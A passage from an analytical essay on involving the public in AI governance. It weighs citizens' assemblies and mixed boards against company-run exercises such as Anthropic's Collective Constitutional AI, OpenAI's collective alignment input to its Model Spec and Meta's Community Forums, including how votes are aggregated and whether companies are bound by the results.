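A lottery still depends on who accepts the invitation, but other methods attract an even narrower group. A letter can reach people who had never considered serving and would not have been looking for an advertisement. Organisers can also make it easier to accept. Belgium paid each member €320, arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away, and only three of the 60 dropped out. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would reduce self-selection further, but few people would accept being forced onto a board for three years. A standing board takes much more time than an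 assembly, so its volunteers would probably be even less typical of the public.

### Who briefs the members?

People who know little about a subject depend on whoever explains it to them. Petit and Oleart (2026) attended all of the Belgian panel's sessions and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers had too much control. The more than 40 experts came largely from universities, consultancies and business, with none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers thought the members had become too critical of AI early on, so they changed the mix of experts for the last session. When one member asked why a discussion of AI in warfare had left out Israel, a moderator cut in and moved on to someone else.

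Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that officials use a panel to make existing policy look like the public's own choice. Their evidence about the procedure is strong, though they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. Their account of the results is less convincing. They write that the panel gave little attention to environmental effects and favoured low taxes and private investment. But in their report, the panel members devote a chapter to AI's environmental footprint, suggest financial penalties for wasteful uses, call monopolies a danger to democracy and describe a universal basic income as "a valid avenue".

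The Swiss assembly had a more obvious conflict of interest. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture on AI and spoke again the next day. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They might have proposed it anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But members can notice that a speaker is biased without realising that a critic they have never heard of was left out.

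In both countries, members became more favourable to AI. The Belgians' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that it threatened jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have heard too few people with good reasons to fear it. Nobody can tell which without a comparison group that heard different experts.

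Organisers could test whether the choice of speakers affects an assembly's conclusions by splitting the assembly into two groups. A trade union would choose half of the speakers for one group, and a business federation would choose half for the other. If both groups reached similar conclusions, the choice of speakers probably mattered little. At a minimum, an organiser with a stake in the result shouldn't choose the speakers alone, and members should be able to call speakers of their own.

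### Is AI too complicated?

Another objection is that ordinary people can't understand AI well enough in a few weekends. Petit and Oleart describe a 2023 EU panel on virtual worlds at which a participant was still asking what the metaverse was while the group finished its recommendations. But members' early questions had received joke answers from an improvised theatre troupe alongside the real ones, so the briefing was at least partly to blame.

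DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that a wide variety of people can deal with complex questions under the right conditions. This is plausible for questions about values. To choose between the strict and lenient settings in the benefits office, for example, members need to know how many errors each finds and how many people each wrongly flags, but not how the program calculates its scores.

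Other parts of a board's work are harder to learn. Judging whether a company's test would reveal that a model can help design a weapon may require years of training, and some of the evidence may be secret. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* therefore suggests limiting an assembly to setting out the values that institutions should follow and later reviewing whether they had done so. It would leave technical judgements, sensitive information and emergencies to others.

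### Nobody can vote them out

Voters can remove a politician after a bad decision, but an assembly chosen by lot will already have disbanded. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many", because everyone else would have to defer blindly to a small group they didn't choose. It isn't enough for the group to resemble the population, since after six days of briefings, a bus driver on the panel might support a policy that most other bus drivers, who weren't briefed, would reject.

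Voters can't remove board members drawn by lot, but they can't remove most members of existing AI boards either. If a lottery replaces experts whom a company picked, the public loses no control. A member who can serve only once also doesn't have to worry about reappointment, although a company could still offer that person a job afterwards.

The objection is much stronger when a board with binding powers takes decisions away from elected politicians. Ireland avoided this problem by letting its assemblies recommend constitutional changes and then putting them to a referendum. A city can't hold a referendum on every cut-off in a benefits program, but its elected council could vote on a panel's recommendations and publish reasons for rejecting any of them.

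### The people most at risk

A perfectly representative board gives a small group very few seats. If benefit claimants make up 1% of a city's population, an unrestricted draw will often leave them out.

| Members drawn by lot | Chance that none is a claimant |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 60 | 55% |
| 150 | 22% |

The city would need about 230 members to have a 90% chance of including at least one claimant, and more if claimants were less likely than other people to volunteer. If only one claimant were chosen, the other 229 members would never have depended on the office's decisions.

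A quota for claimants would guarantee them seats, but someone would have to decide which groups deserve quotas. Separate quotas can also miss people who belong to two groups. A 20-member board could meet quotas of ten women and four migrants without including any migrant women. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports that the team behind an EU-funded project wants assemblies to take account of such overlaps. But each additional quota makes volunteers' chances of selection less equal, and a small board soon runs out of seats.

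### Mixed boards

A board can combine a lottery with reserved seats for affected people. A 15-member board for the benefits office might have seven people drawn by lot from the city, four nominated by claimants' organisations and four experts. No group would have a majority, but any two could pass a proposal. The claimants would bring knowledge of the system, while the members drawn by lot would have no organisation or employer to please. If the claimants and the experts disagreed, each would have to persuade some of the people drawn by lot.

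The Irish convention that recommended same-sex marriage is a precedent for a mixed board. Two-thirds of its members were citizens drawn by lot, and most of the others were politicians. The politicians could explain the convention's reasons to their colleagues in parliament, which would have been harder for private citizens. But politicians are practised speakers and can dominate a discussion. A mixed AI board would have the same problem with its experts, especially if they served for five years and the citizens for one. To limit this, the board could let the members drawn by lot meet separately before each vote, with their own adviser.

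The city could also divide the work between two bodies. An assembly of 60 people drawn by lot could decide how many wrongful investigations the city should accept to find one more error. If it set the limit at four, a smaller board of claimants and statisticians would have to reject the strict setting, which leads to 5.7 wrongful investigations for each additional error found. A year later, a newly drawn assembly could check how many people the office had actually investigated and ask the board to explain any difference.

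## Can the public set the rules without sitting on a board?

An assembly drawn by lot takes several weekends and seats a few dozen people. Since 2023, AI companies have also tried asking a thousand or more people how a chatbot should behave, then using the answers to write or revise its rules. This lets far more people take part without joining a board, but so far the companies have controlled how the answers are used.

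### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The chatbot then learns to give answers like the ones picked. Because the principles are in plain English, people without technical training can write them.

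In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public try setting the rules for an AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI should behave and added 1,127 statements of their own. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275 statements.

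Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

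About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The two models were about equally capable. The one trained on the public's principles scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school maths, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the one trained on Anthropic's principles. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. They rated the Anthropic-principles model slightly more harmless, but the gap was barely statistically significant and equivalent to that model winning about 53% of comparisons.

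The models differed most clearly in a test of whether they fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The public's model was less biased on all nine characteristics tested, especially disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the difference small. Both models' opinions were still closer to liberals' than to conservatives'.

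The experiment doesn't show that the public's principle about disability caused the lower bias, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet checked this for individual principles. The two models were built for research, so the experiment did not in itself change how Anthropic's products behaved.

### How to combine the answers

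The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, because multiplying the two groups' support gives a small group much more influence than a simple vote would. Suppose 900 participants in one group and 100 in another vote on three statements.

| Statement | Support in large group | Support in small group | Overall support | Score |
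|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| C | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 0.67 |

All three statements pass a majority vote. If a statement needs a majority in each group, A fails. Under the 0.723 cut-off, C fails too, although it has more overall support than B and most of the small group wants it.

The cut-off is therefore very strict. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% in each. If the software had sorted the same people into three groups, a statement with equal support in all three would have needed about 90% in each, and B would have failed as well. The number of groups is a technical choice that few participants would have noticed, yet it can determine which principles pass.

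A strict rule suits principles that almost everyone accepts, such as honesty, but it leaves out whatever people disagree about. The researchers dropped one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. A chatbot trained on the result will still get questions about compulsory vaccination, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

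The rule also protects only the minorities that the software identifies, and the software grouped people by how they voted, not by shared disability or religion. If blind people made up 1% of each group, a principle that harmed them could score 0.98 even if every blind person voted against it. A small group can also block a principle that protects other people. If 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one want a chatbot not to insult immigrants, the principle scores 0.57 and fails.

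No way of counting votes solves this problem entirely. Respondents to the Moral Machine survey preferred to save executives over homeless people, and counting their answers differently wouldn't have made that preference fair. A better safeguard is to set some basic protections before the vote, as national constitutions do, and let the public decide the rest.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

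OpenAI asked people to judge a chatbot's answers rather than write principles for it. The company publishes rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, reviewed prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable. All participants had to be able to read English. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

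An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, but this is weaker support for the rules than it might seem. OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers. The ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers that the written rules did not clearly require. If agreement was measured on pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

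The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI model each looked for rule changes that would better reflect the participants' views. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals but did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

One change to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. The earlier wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, already allowed "general persuasive political content", so this was more a clarification than a new permission.

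OpenAI turned down two requests that would have changed much more. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said the first carried the danger of large-scale political targeting, and that erotica needed more research and product development.

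These reasons are fairly good. Someone ranking answers might see no harm in helping one user write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The harm is easier to see if a campaign can order a million such letters, each tailored to its recipient. OpenAI acknowledged that its method didn't ask people to weigh such trade-offs, including the one between erotica and children's safety.

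The company changed course on erotica in October 2025, less than two months after publishing the results, when Sam Altman announced "erotica for verified adults" (O'Brien, *Dating chatbot expert*, 2025). It delayed the feature twice, then shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

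OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that the age-checking system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. Survey respondents who had supported erotica could not have known this figure, and many might have changed their minds if they had.

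### Meta's Community Forums

Meta runs Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read background material, discuss proposals in small groups by video and question experts, then answer the same survey again.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about chatbots held in October 2023. It had 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. They spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals. The table shows support for four of these before and after the discussions.

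| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations to improve the service, even if the user isn't told | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Use data such as the user's online activity to personalise chats | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
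| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |

Of these proposals, only the one on past conversations produced a statistically clear shift in opinion in all four countries. People seem to have cared more about whether users know what a chatbot is doing than about what it does. They also became more positive about AI in general, as members of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies did.

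The researchers also surveyed 1,108 people who took no part in the discussions, to check whether the discussions caused such changes. This is a better test than either assembly had. But only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of those assigned to the comparison group finished, so the forum's participants may have been more interested in AI to begin with. About 60% of them had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

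Meta has since held two more forums on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta lists 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024, and 503 in India and the United States in November 2025. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), the 2024 forum again had a comparison group, of 1,033 people.

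### The company chooses the questions and the countries

Small changes in a question can reverse the answer. After the 2023 discussions, 38% of the Brazilians agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". But 64% agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, whether or not they are informed. Anyone who agreed with the second statement should also accept informed users having romantic relationships with chatbots, at least where that is legal. A company that wanted to sell a romantic chatbot and its critics could therefore each quote a figure that supports their position.

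Meta's choice of countries matters too. After the discussions, support for using people's online activity to personalise chats ranged from 32% in Germany to 65% in Brazil. If Meta had weighted the four countries equally and adopted whatever the average favoured, the proposal would have failed, with 49.8% support. Without Germany, it would have passed with 55.6%.

Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the forum as four separate deliberations. A company could also set different defaults in each country, and OpenAI has suggested that future work might define several sets of defaults. This would suit personalisation, where a German and a Brazilian can each have the setting most of their compatriots prefer. But national defaults would be a bad way to decide whether a chatbot may demean a religious minority, because the minority most in need of protection may live in a country where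 most people dislike it. The forum's participants saw this danger, and in all four countries most of them wanted chatbots to draw on the views of national organisations only if those views respected human rights and didn't marginalise anyone.

The people a company invites are rarely those its systems have harmed. Anthropic's experiment included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots had been confused. The organisers also couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. A benefit claimant who has never used a chatbot might still lose money because a caseworker relied on one, but would not have been invited.

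A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025 and found that 64% feared losing jobs to AI. The sample was about 50 times as large as in the 2023 experiment, but the questions were about hopes and fears. A company can learn from the answers what worries people, but not which rule to adopt.

### Can anyone make a company use the answers?

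None of these exercises bound the company that ran it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one of several sources of changes to the company's rules, and staff from various departments approve the final version. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) states that Meta published its results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them. Meta describes only one product change, a tool called mute assist, which an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds contributed to.

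A company could bind itself before the vote by publishing the questions, the method of combining the answers and the level of support a rule needs, and by promising to adopt every rule that passes or explain each refusal within 90 days. OpenAI did give reasons for its two main refusals, which is more than many companies do for their advisory boards. But it could choose which refusals to explain, because it had not said beforehand what would count as a public decision.

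An unconditional promise would be risky, as the age-checking figures show. It would also be hard to verify, because a rule can appear in a document without changing a model's behaviour. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in March 2026 it published a set of tests to track where they fall short.

### What a board can add

Unlike a survey, which ends when people submit their answers, a board can return to a question when the facts change. In 2023 Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no way to report anything. AI agents can now act on a user's behalf, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question that a standing board could reconsider.

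A board can also ask for evidence that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. In the benefits office described earlier, 1,000 residents might have approved the strict setting based on the office's original figures. Once a former claimant had shown that each extra error found led to about twice as many wrongful investigations as those figures suggested, the office would not have known whether the residents still approved. Board members could have examined the claimant's evidence, explained why it mattered and voted again. A year later, they could have checked how many people the office had investigated.

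These advantages depend on the board's powers. Members who can't see test results or call their own meetings can do little more than people who answer a survey.

One advantage of surveys is that outsiders can check them. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their participants' responses, so a critic can recount the votes under a different rule and see which principles would have survived. Outsiders can't check most company boards this way, but a board that used a public survey could publish the responses alongside its decision, and would then have to explain where its decision differed from them.
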